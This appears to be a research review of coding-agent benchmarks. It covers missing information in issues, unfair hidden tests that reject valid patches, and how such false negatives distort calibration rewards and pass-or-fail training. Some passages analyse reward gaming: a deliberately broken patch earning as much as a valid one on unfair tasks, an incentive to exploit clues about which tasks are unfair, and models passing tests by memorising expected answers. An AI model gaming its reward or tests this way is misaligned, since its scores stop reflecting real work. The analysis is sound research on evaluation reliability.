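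Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied what information real vague issues lack. They took 112 SWE-bench issues that reviewers had scored 2 or 3 for clarity and categorised the reviewers' explanations. Of these issues, 37 per cent lacked details of how to implement the fix and 12 per cent lacked steps to reproduce the problem. Removing these kinds of information from clear issues cut an open model's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Asking questions recovered much of the loss. A small model that they trained to ask for useful information a user could plausibly know helped the agent as much as GPT-5 did, while asking an average of 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1.

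For self-assessment, it matters more whether models notice on their own that something is missing. In a second *Ambig-SWE* experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full issue or a summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked nothing on 44 per cent of the summaries. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut this to 18 per cent, and it rarely asked about full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the instructions.

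Newer models did poorly on a harder version of this test. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues had people insert three to five gaps into each of 150 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Pro. The gaps were missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. Given the information to resolve every gap, four leading models from early 2026 solved 67 to 85 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 1 to 9 per cent. The drop is steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass, and the models asked about only 24 to 36 per cent of them.

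A model that doesn't ask a clarifying question may still have noticed that the task is ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues describe some attempts in which the model held a wrong belief and didn't notice that anything was missing, and others in which it recognised that it was uncertain but made the error anyway. In the second case, the model might still report a suitably low probability that its code is correct if asked. The experiments on clarifying questions don't measure this, so they are only indirect evidence about self-assessment.

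Models can get better at asking for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for relevant questions. Its questions and success rate both improved, including on a kind of task it hadn't trained on. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used a separate agent to spot missing information. Their system solved 69.4 per cent of tasks on vague versions of SWE-bench Verified issues, against 61.2 per cent for a single agent using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests another way of choosing questions, reports that methods that leave the decision to the model, as Edwards and Schuster's does, still often miss necessary questions.

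The newest models ask good questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 paid jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, and an agent must question a simulated client before it builds the software. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent on questions about what the client wanted, and 67 of its 100 programs passed every acceptance test. The client's answers and the tests come from the same list of requirements, so an agent can learn what the tests will check by asking the client. SWE-bench tasks have no client to ask. The SWE-Clar instructions also tell the agent to clarify critical details, so the results don't show how often it would notice gaps unprompted.

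An agent has little reason to ask about a requirement when the description shows no sign of it, as with the second space in the OpenLibrary task. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 command-line and workflow tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. When the goal was unclear, agents finished far fewer tasks, in part because some stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished almost as many tasks as before, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. The evaluator enforced the original restrictions even where the description no longer mentioned them, so some agents broke rules they had never been told. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would recover much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations.

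## How often valid solutions are marked as failures

Most published figures on unfair tests count tasks. A label belongs to a single patch, though, and a test that could reject some valid patch may reject very few in practice. Suppose an agent submits one patch for each of 100 tasks, and 20 of the tasks have a faulty test that rejects half of all valid patches. The agent writes 90 valid patches, 18 of them for the tasks with faulty tests, and 10 invalid ones. Nine valid patches then fail, and so do the 10 invalid ones if the tests catch them all. Three different rates describe this one situation:

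| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty-task share | Tasks with a test that would reject some valid patch, out of all tasks | 20 of 100, or 20 per cent |
| False-negative rate | Valid patches that fail, out of all valid patches | 9 of 90, or 10 per cent |
| Valid share of failures | Valid patches that fail, out of all patches that fail | 9 of 19, or 47 per cent |

The false-negative rate is the share of good patches that go unrewarded. The valid share of failures is the share of failing labels that are wrong, which matters more to someone looking at a failed patch that the model was confident about. Human reviews of benchmarks measure only the share of tasks that are faulty.

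Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, compared 33 studies of how tests and reviewers judge patches, but declined to pool the error rates. The studies calculate error rates from different totals, and some deliberately examine samples with many suspicious patches.

### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants. The developers who passed didn't have to know the projects beforehand, but they got time to study the code. Three developers independently rated each task's issue and tests on the 0-to-3 scales, where 2 and 3 count as severe.

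OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings. By that rule, 38.3 per cent of tasks had an underspecified description and 61.1 per cent had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent of tasks for these or other major problems. About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

The two faults overlap heavily. The shares of tasks with unclear descriptions and with suspect tests add up to 99.4 per cent, but OpenAI removed only 68.3 per cent of tasks, so at least 31 per cent had both faults. At least four in five tasks with an unclear description therefore also had suspect tests. This would be expected if both ratings often reflect the same mismatch between the tests and the description.

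OpenAI calls this filter "likely to be overzealous", because any one of the three reviewers could remove a task. If each reviewer wrongly flagged one fair task in ten, independently of the others, together they would remove 27 per cent of the fair tasks. The share of individual ratings that were severe could be anywhere from 20 per cent to 61 per cent, given the 61.1 per cent figure for tests, depending on whether the reviewers never flagged the same task or always agreed.

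Aggarwal and Hu applied a much stricter count to the published ratings. They found 112 of the 1,699 tasks (7 per cent) where all three reviewers thought the tests likely to reject valid solutions, rated the issue as clear and recorded no other major problem. This count excludes tasks whose issue was also unclear, so it understates how often all three reviewers faulted the tests. The true share of faulty tasks in the original SWE-bench probably lies between 7 and 61 per cent.

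Model scores offer some evidence that the screening removed unfair tasks. GPT-4o solved 16 per cent of the original SWE-bench and 33.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, each time with the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model read files and run commands). If the tasks that survived screening were like those in Verified, these scores imply that GPT-4o had solved roughly 8 per cent of the removed tasks. Its score would have risen to about 50 per cent if every removed task had been impossible. The screening therefore discarded some solvable tasks, but GPT-4o solved the removed tasks about a quarter as often as the tasks that were kept.

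The score would also have risen if the reviewers had just removed the hard tasks. To check whether this explained the rise, OpenAI compared scores within bands of difficulty, based on the reviewers' estimates of how long each task would take a developer. Scores rose within the bands too, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain the most tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, an older subset chosen to be easier, scores within each band had apparently stayed about the same. This makes it likely that many of the discarded tasks were infeasible, but it doesn't show how many.

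### OpenAI's two audits of 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

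The reviewers found material faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were narrow (tied to implementation details), and in 18.8 per cent they were wide (checking unrequested functionality). Another 5.1 per cent had assorted other problems. OpenAI describes the whole 59.4 per cent as tasks whose tests reject correct submissions, but the 54.3 per cent with narrow or wide tests is a firmer figure for such tasks.

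OpenAI picked these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and tests that reject valid patches are one reason models fail. The 59.4 per cent therefore doesn't represent the whole benchmark. The narrow and wide tests affect about 75 tasks, or 15 per cent of all 500. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, some of which may also have unfair tests. A model can pass an unfair test by happening to make the same choice as the developers, or by remembering theirs. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

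For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI selected tasks differently, using an automatic filter that analysed the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 twice. In one review, AI agents with access to the repository investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automatic analysis.

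In the final count, the agents judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's widely quoted estimate of about 30 per cent lies between the two. The engineers' judgements about what was wrong matched the agents' category in 74 per cent of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task.

Much of the difference in the totals comes from tests that are too weak. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests barely check the requested feature, a fault that produces false positives. Weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, against 4.1 per cent for the agents. Without those tasks, the share counted as broken drops to 24.7 per cent for the engineers and 23.3 per cent for the agents. The two reviews thus found nearly the same number of tasks with some other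 main fault, usually one that makes valid patches fail. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

People outside OpenAI have reported similar figures with less documentation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and most often found tests that were too lenient. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable.

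SWE-Bench Pro also shows why the share of faulty tasks is a poor guide to how often valid patches are rejected. When OpenAI published its audit, the best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. They failed only 19.7 per cent, so even by the agents' lower count of faulty tasks, at least 8 per cent of the benchmark consisted of tasks that the models passed but OpenAI considers broken. This is partly because some tests are weak, but a strict test also accepts a valid patch that happens to use the expected name or value.

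### Finding unfair tests with models

Most trainers can't afford six engineers per task for thousands of training tasks. Aggarwal and Hu tried to get the same kind of verdict from two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model read the task description and the hidden tests, then scored the task on the 1-to-4 scale for overly specific tests. A task counted as flagged only if both models gave it a 3 or 4.

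To measure the error rate, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks already known to be either overly specific or fair. The overly specific ones were the 112 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had unanimously judged to be so, plus 75 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another research group had repaired because the tests were too narrow. The fair ones were 157 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that all three reviewers had cleared and nearly every top leaderboard entry had solved. Aggarwal and Hu wrote their instructions to the models using 40 per cent of these tasks, then tested the instructions once, unchanged, on the other 206.

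On those 206 tasks, the pair flagged 89 per cent of the overly specific ones (100 of 112) and 4 per cent of the fair ones (4 of 94). They caught 97 per cent of the overly specific tasks from the old SWE-bench but only 78 per cent of those from SWE-Bench Pro, where descriptions are longer and state many names and messages, so missing details are harder to see. Claude Opus 5.5 alone did as well as the pair. Requiring both models to agree helped mainly by reducing the number of fair tasks flagged by GPT-6.1 Sol, which alone flagged 18 per cent of them.

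The pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23 per cent) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35 per cent). If the error rates from the test set applied to every task in Verified, correcting for them would lower the Verified figure only slightly, to 22.5 per cent. But the test set contains only clear cases, and the models probably make more mistakes on tasks that reviewers would disagree about.

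The 23 per cent is consistent with the minimum of 15 per cent from OpenAI's audit. The 35 per cent is harder to reconcile with the 23 to 25 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that had a main fault other than weak tests. Unlike OpenAI's investigators, the two models couldn't see the repository, so they may have flagged too many tasks. No SWE-Bench Pro tasks were known to be fair, so nobody has measured how often the two models wrongly flag tasks from that benchmark. OpenAI may also have missed faults in tasks that its filter passed.

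Zhang and colleagues required stronger evidence in their audit of SWE-Gym, the training collection. They used the same two models, but also showed them the relevant code from the repository. When a model suspected an assertion, a coding agent had to write a different fix that followed the issue, and the task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected that fix when run. The 55 per cent they arrived at is therefore based on test runs as well as reading. The models still had to judge whether the alternative fix was reasonable, so two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that the task left the disputed detail open for 33 of 45 suspected assertions. Of 30 assertions that the audit had cleared, one researcher thought the same of only 3 and the other of only 1.

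Humans had not screened SWE-Gym's tasks, and its 55 per cent is close to the 61.1 per cent that OpenAI's reviewers flagged in the unscreened SWE-bench. The methods differ too much for this similarity to mean much. Still, trainers who build tasks automatically from pull requests should probably expect a share of faulty tasks closer to these figures than to the 23 per cent in SWE-bench Verified, where three reviewers checked each task.

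Unfair tests are concentrated in the tasks that models fail. Zhang and colleagues used models to look for faults in a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, without showing them how often a 9-billion-parameter model solved each one. Among tasks that the 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, 74 per cent had a test that rejected correct fixes and that the researchers couldn't remedy by rewriting the task description. Among tasks that it sometimes solved, the share was 20 per cent.

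Aggarwal and Hu found the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the top 30 leaderboard entries solved 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the others. Harder tasks are more likely to be flagged, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, which exceeded 50 percentage points at every difficulty level that OpenAI's reviewers had assigned.

### Regrading the failed patches

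A low success rate on flagged tasks doesn't show that the failed patches were correct, because the models could have flagged tasks that are difficult for some other reason. Aggarwal and Hu tested this by loosening the suspect tests and running the failed patches again.

They took the patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries and kept those that failed at least one fail-to-pass test but broke no existing behaviour. The flagged tasks had 2,186 such patches. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests for each task, with instructions to relax only what the description leaves open and to decline if it saw nothing unfair. It received the reference fix and the two judges' explanations, but none of the patches to be regraded.

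For every loosened set of tests, at least one fail-to-pass test still had to fail on the old code, the reference fix had to pass everything, and patches that had passed before had to pass again. Claude produced acceptable tests for 93 of 108 tasks and declined the other 15, and all the patches for those 15 tasks remained marked as failures. Overall, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61 per cent) passed.

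Weakening any test, fair or unfair, lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu ran the same procedure on tasks that neither judge had flagged. In one version, they told Claude that reviewers had found the tests fair, but that it must still loosen the one requirement that a correct fix written differently would be most likely to miss. In another, they gave Claude no findings from the judges and allowed it to decline.

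| Tasks | Instructions to the loosening model | Failed patches | Passed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | Use the judges' findings, or decline | 2,186 | 61 per cent |
| Flagged by both judges | No findings given, may decline | 2,186 | 49 per cent |
| Flagged by neither judge | Must loosen one requirement | 417 | 29 per cent |
| Flagged by neither judge | No findings given, may decline | 417 | 0 per cent |

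When Claude was allowed to decline to loosen a task's tests, it declined for all 79 unflagged tasks, so none of their patches passed. This is weaker support than it looks because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges that decided which tasks to flag, so its choices about which tests to loosen partly repeat its earlier judgments.

The forced version is the more informative control, and its 29 per cent is substantial. Of the 120 patches that passed, 96 came from five tasks. On the other 74 tasks, 8 per cent of the patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of the five tasks. In four of them, the patches they read fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the original test had rightly covered. Forced loosening thus mostly let through incomplete patches on a handful of tasks, and this may also happen on flagged tasks.

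The 61 per cent figure is best read as an upper bound on how many of the 2,186 patches were valid, because a patch can pass the loosened tests and still be wrong in a respect they no longer check. The three conditions guard against tests that accept the old code or reject the reference fix, but not against tests that are too lenient. For pylint-4661, where the issue asks for data to go under `~/.local/share`, the loosened test accepts nearly any absolute path with "pylint" in it. All 30 regraded patches passed, and a patch that wrote to `/tmp/pylint` would have passed too. Aggarwal and Hu read only a small sample of the patches that passed.

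The experiment supports the claim that many failed patches on flagged tasks are valid, but it doesn't establish exactly how many. Subtracting the control's 29 per cent from the 61 per cent leaves 32 per cent, which would underestimate the share of valid patches if the flagged requirements really are unfair. Dropping an unfair requirement lets in valid patches, rather than the bad ones that get in when a fair requirement is dropped. The confidence interval for the difference is also wide, from 14 to 50 percentage points, because patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together.

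### From regraded patches to error rates

The top 30 entries made 15,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 11,162 passed. Another 1,331 passed only after regrading. If all these patches were valid, a rough estimate of the false-negative rate is 1,331 out of 12,493, or about 11 per cent. But some of the patches that originally passed were certainly wrong. Aggarwal and Hu cite work on SWE-ABS, a set of stronger tests that rejected about 20 per cent of the patches the original tests had accepted from top entries. Removing a fifth of the original passes raises the estimate to 13 per cent.

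Nearly all of these errors would come from the flagged tasks. The entries passed only 1,076 times on those tasks, so more than half of their valid patches failed.

The valid share of failures is much higher than the false-negative rate. The top 30 entries failed 2,434 times on tasks that both judges flagged and 812 times on tasks that neither did. With no valid patches among the 812, as in the version where Claude could decline, the estimate is

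valid share of failures ≈ 1,331 / (2,434 + 812) = 1,331 / 3,246 ≈ 41 per cent

If the regrading is right, about two in five failing labels for these agents were wrong.

The estimate leaves out the 87 tasks that only one judge flagged, because Aggarwal and Hu used them to develop their instructions for loosening tests. Judging by the leaderboard scores, those tasks account for about 590 more failed patches. Valid patches would make up 35 per cent of all failures if none of these were valid, and 50 per cent if all of them were.

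It also counts some patches as invalid without regrading them. About 640 of the 3,246 failures broke at least one test of existing behaviour, and Aggarwal and Hu excluded these from the start. Probably few of them were valid, since a patch is supposed to leave existing behaviour alone. Zhang and colleagues found only three SWE-Gym tasks whose tests of existing behaviour wrongly required the old behaviour. The patches for the 15 tasks whose tests Claude declined to loosen also count as invalid, as do any valid patches that failed because both judges overlooked an unfair test.

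A larger error in the other direction probably makes the estimate too high, because every patch that passed a loosened test is counted as valid. Using the 49 per cent that passed when Claude didn't see the judges' findings, the share falls from 41 to 33 per cent. It would fall further if many of those patches were also incomplete, but nobody has read enough of them to say how far. For tasks like scikit-learn-14520, whether a patch is valid also depends on whose reading of the issue one accepts.

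The 41 per cent figure comes from one group of agents on one benchmark. The 30 entries date from May 2025 to February 2026 and were the best of 155 public submissions. Several share an underlying model, so they are likely to make the same reasonable choice and fail the same test.

The only comparable data on a weaker model in the middle of training come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a 9-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym tasks. For two of the runs, they took the failed attempts on the 142 tasks with unfair tests, switched off the assertions they considered unfair, and ran the tests again. Of 3,613 failed attempts, 706 (19.5 per cent) then passed. They could switch off only about half of the unfair assertions automatically. On the 29 tasks where they could switch off all of them, 31 per cent of the failed attempts passed. The equivalent figure for the leaderboard entries on flagged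 tasks is 55 per cent of all failures.

The two runs contained about 20,500 attempts across all 512 tasks, and about 9,800 of them failed, judging by the average reward. The 706 valid-looking patches make up about 7 per cent of these failures. The true share is probably higher because many unfair assertions stayed in place, but it is still likely to be well below the 41 per cent for the leaderboard entries.

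### Why the share rises as agents improve

Part of the difference between 7 and 41 per cent may come from the tasks and the methods. But a weaker model should have a lower valid share of failures even with identical tests, because most of its failures are real ones. Let *v* be the share of an agent's patches that are valid, *f* the false-negative rate and *g* the share of invalid patches that pass. Then

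valid share of failures = *vf* / (*vf* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *g*))

As the agent improves, *v* approaches 1 and the invalid failures in the denominator disappear, but the valid ones don't. With *f* fixed at 10 per cent and *g* at zero, the result is:

| Valid patches | Patches that pass | Valid share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 27 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 54 per cent | 13 per cent |
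| 90 per cent | 81 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 88 per cent | 83 per cent |

The tests are equally likely to reject a valid solution in every row. For the weakest agent, a failing label is almost always right, and someone who checked a few dozen failures by hand might conclude that the tests were fine. For the strongest agent, a failing label is wrong five times out of six. A measurement made with one generation of models therefore doesn't apply to the next. The 41 per cent figure comes from entries dated February 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved a good deal since.

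Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a growing share of agents' remaining failures comes from problems in the tasks. After they repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, the best agent solved 99.4 per cent of those that remained.

The valid share of failures may not rise, because *f* also depends on the agent. An agent that gets better at guessing or remembering what the tests expect will have fewer of its valid patches rejected. If *f* falls fast enough, the share can stay level or drop. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved suggest that some guessing or remembering is already happening.

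In the SWE-Gym training runs, however, the model rarely learned to pass the worst tests. Zhang and colleagues tracked tasks that the model had never solved before training. Some had an unfair test that no change to the task description could fix, or that the researchers had tried and failed to repair. The model's success rate on these tasks stayed at 0.8 per cent during training, while it reached 7.6 per cent on the tasks that had passed their audit.

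## What false negatives do to a reward for calibrated prediction

A model that earns reward for predicting the label has to allow for the tests' mistakes as well as its own. Let *p* be the probability that its patch is valid, *a* the chance that a valid patch fails the hidden tests, and *b* the chance that an invalid patch passes them. A patch can pass either by being valid and escaping a false negative or by being invalid and slipping through. The probability of passing, *m*, is the sum of the two:

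*m* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the programs and models that decide rewards, uses the same relation to describe how any faulty checker distorts a reward.

### The best report

The Brier score belongs to a family called proper scoring rules. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is proper if nobody can improve their average score by stating anything other than the true probability of the outcome. Here the outcome is that the patch passes the hidden tests. If the model reports *q*, its average Brier score is

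*m*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *m*)*q*² = *m*(1 − *m*) + (*q* − *m*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *m*. The model therefore does best by reporting the probability of passing, even if someone asked it for the probability that the patch is valid.

Suppose a patch has a 90 per cent chance of being valid, the tests reject 30 per cent of valid patches, and no invalid patch passes. The patch then passes with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the model gets its best average Brier score, 0.233, by reporting 0.63. Reporting 0.9, the correct probability that the patch is valid, gives a worse score of 0.306. RLCR subtracts the Brier score from the pass-or-fail reward, so the average reward is 0.397 for reporting 0.63 and 0.324 for reporting 0.9. With perfect labels, reporting 0.9 would give an average reward of 0.81.

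Tan and colleagues call the reward lost by a suboptimal report the "miscalibration penalty". For the Brier score it is (*q* − *m*)², so when *b* is zero, a model that reports *p* loses (*ap*)², which grows with the square of the false-negative rate *a*. For the patch above, the loss is 0.008 if the tests reject a tenth of valid patches, 0.073 if they reject three tenths, and 0.81 if they reject them all. The model therefore has little incentive to report something other than *p* unless the false-negative rate is high.

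Another proper scoring rule would have the same best report but different penalties. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty when a patch fails is −ln(1 − *q*). If a valid patch wrongly fails, raising the report from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles this penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. The logarithmic score would therefore penalize very confident reports much more heavily for false negatives.

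The proof by Damani and colleagues that RLCR rewards a model for reporting its true probability of being correct still holds, but "correct" here means "marked correct". Their labels came from exact string matching on HotpotQA and from an automatic answer checker on mathematics, so their low calibration errors are relative to those checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based mathematics checker that rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. With labels from that checker, a model that is rightly certain of its answer should report a confidence of about 0.90.

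Tan and colleagues also assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. An underspecified task has no such set until someone chooses an interpretation. The hidden tests fix one interpretation, and the theorems then apply to correctness under that interpretation.

False positives raise the best report, and the regrading by Aggarwal and Hu allows a rough estimate of how much. If every patch that passed their loosened tests was valid, and a fifth of the original passes were wrong, then *a* was about 0.13 and *b* about 0.47 for the top agents on SWE-bench Verified. The best report would then be 0.83 for a patch with a 90 per cent chance of being valid, and 0.67 for one with a 50 per cent chance. Weak tests would raise the reports on doubtful patches more than strict tests would lower those on good ones. The examples below set *b* to zero to isolate the effect of false negatives.

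### Yes-or-no claims

A trainer can also ask the model to claim either that the patch works or that it doesn't, and give a reward of 1 if the claim matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Claiming success then earns *m* on average and claiming failure earns 1 − *m*, so the model should claim success only if *m* is above one half.

If a patch has a 65 per cent chance of being valid and the tests again reject 30 per cent of valid patches, its chance of passing is 0.455. The model then earns an average reward of 0.455 for claiming success and 0.545 for claiming failure, so it does best by claiming failure even though the patch is probably valid.

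If the tests reject 30 per cent of valid patches, the model should claim success only for patches with at least a 71 per cent chance of being valid (0.5 ÷ 0.7). If they reject half, claiming success never earns more than claiming failure, even for a patch that is certainly valid. At the 30 per cent rate, false negatives leave many claims unchanged and reverse others: the model should still claim success for a patch with a 90 per cent chance of being valid, but should now claim failure for one with a 65 per cent chance. These reversals are hard to undo. Someone who knows the error rate can convert a stated probability of 0.455 back into 0.65, but "it fails" could mean a 65 per cent chance of being valid or a 5 per cent chance.

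### Even errors and concentrated errors

The effect on self-assessment also depends on which valid patches the tests reject. Errors are evenly spread if every valid patch has the same chance of failing, regardless of the task or how the model solved it. For example, a server that crashed during three test runs in ten would produce evenly spread errors.

Even errors shrink every report by the same factor. With *a* at 0.3, a patch with a 90 per cent chance of being valid gets 0.63 and one with a 50 per cent chance gets 0.35. The better patch still has the higher number, so a team that uses the reports only to decide which patches to review first loses nothing. A team that knows the error rates can also recover the probability that a patch is valid:

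*p* = (*m* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The best reports still rank the patches correctly as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the best report is the same for every patch, and if it is more than 1, the model earns the most reward by giving better patches lower numbers.

Errors have a different effect when they are concentrated in certain tasks. For example, one task might have sound tests, while another has a description that allows several readings and tests that accept only one. If the model always chooses a different reading, all its valid patches for the second task fail. If it writes equally many valid patches for each task, the tests reject half of them, and a correction based on that average would double every report.

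| Patch | Chance of being valid | Best report, even errors | Doubled | Best report, concentrated errors | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good patch, sound task | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Weak patch, sound task | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Good patch, unfair task | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak patch, unfair task | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

When the errors are even, doubling the reports gives the right answer in every row. When the errors are concentrated, the reports on the sound task are already right, so doubling them makes the weak patch look good and raises the good patch to an impossible 1.8. On the unfair task, the best report is 0 however good the patch is, so rescaling can't correct it. The weak patch on the sound task also ranks above the good patch on the unfair one. The reward no longer encourages good work on the unfair task, because a deliberately broken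 patch earns as much as a valid one when both are reported as 0.

These figures assume that the model can distinguish the task with unfair tests from the other one. If it can't, the best report for a good patch on either task is the average, 0.45, the same as when the errors are spread evenly. Telling the tasks apart would lower its average Brier score on good patches from 0.248 to 0.045, so the reward strongly favors using any clue that separates them. The clue could be a request for "a clear error message" that doesn't give the wording, or a memory of failing the same task earlier in training.

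Overly specific tests produce concentrated errors because they apply the same requirement to every patch. The pylint test always fails valid patches that lack a function called `get_annotation`, rather than failing valid patches at random.

In Aggarwal and Hu's data, the false-negative rate was at most about 55 per cent on tasks that both judges flagged and close to zero on tasks that neither flagged. The average was about 11 per cent. At those rates, the best report for a patch with a 90 per cent chance of being valid would be 0.40 on a flagged task and 0.9 on an unflagged one. Correcting for the average rate would change the first to 0.45, which is still far below 0.9, and the second to 1.01, which is not a possible probability.

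Errors cluster in other domains too. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of how alike a mathematics checker's failures were across eight attempts at the same question. The result was 0.53, on a scale where 1 means that attempts at the same question always have the same outcome and 0 means that they are no more alike than attempts at different questions. Some of this similarity may reflect how hard the questions were. Another checker, a language model without reference answers, wrongly rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter.

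Published corrections mostly assume that error rates are the same for every question. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts the reward with a single pair of error rates, estimated from a small set of checked examples, and leaves rates that vary by question to future work. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang tried this type of correction on wrong reference answers that resembled the model's own mistakes, and that it failed even when they supplied the true error rates.

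### Experiments with pass-or-fail rewards

Nearly all the experimental evidence on training with false negatives comes from rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times. Training then strengthens attempts that scored above the group's average and weakens those below it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived that when errors are random, the direction of learning depends on 1 − *a* − *b*, which also multiplies *p* in the formula for the best report. If it is positive, the model improves, but more slowly than with perfect labels. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets worse.

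They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 short Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems before training. It reached 20.8 per cent with accurate results and 16.0 per cent when 70 per cent of correct programs were marked as failing. With half of all results flipped in both directions, it reached 13.4 per cent. When the errors slightly outweighed the signal, it fell to 0.16 per cent.

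Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question or on some property of the answer. Overly specific tests produce systematic errors. The researchers trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. In some runs, the checker rejected correct answers at random. In others, it rejected every correct answer that contained a certain formatting mark, or every one that lacked it.

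*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that arise naturally when a program compares a mathematical answer with a reference. Of 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected, 38.5 per cent were correct according to two language models, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. During training, about 20 per cent of all attempts were false negatives. Xu and colleagues then trained a small model to recheck rejected answers, and compared training with and without it.

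| Study and model | False negatives | Accuracy without them (%) | Accuracy with them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Random, 70% of correct programs | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Random, 50% of correct answers | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | Random, 50% of correct answers | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | Systematic, all answers with the mark | 93.5 | 93.0 |
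| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | Systematic, all answers without the mark | 93.5 | 84.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 54.5 (after the second look) | 51.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Natural | 60.0 (after the second look) | 57.2 |

Gupta and Joshi conclude from this literature that random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower the final result when the amount of training is fixed. Both studies of random errors are consistent with this. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through their data and leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training. Their theory predicts that false negatives make the last stretch of training especially slow, because the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*², where *t* is training time.

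The evidence on systematic false negatives is more mixed. Egashira and colleagues found that they also mostly delay learning, because the model can switch to a format that the checker accepts. Xu and colleagues found that they both slow learning and lower final performance. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, nearly all of the difference comes from one of four benchmarks, which they built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Its scores on the other three changed by about one point or less. Xu and colleagues also chose training questions known to produce false negatives, so the effect on ordinary training data would probably be smaller.

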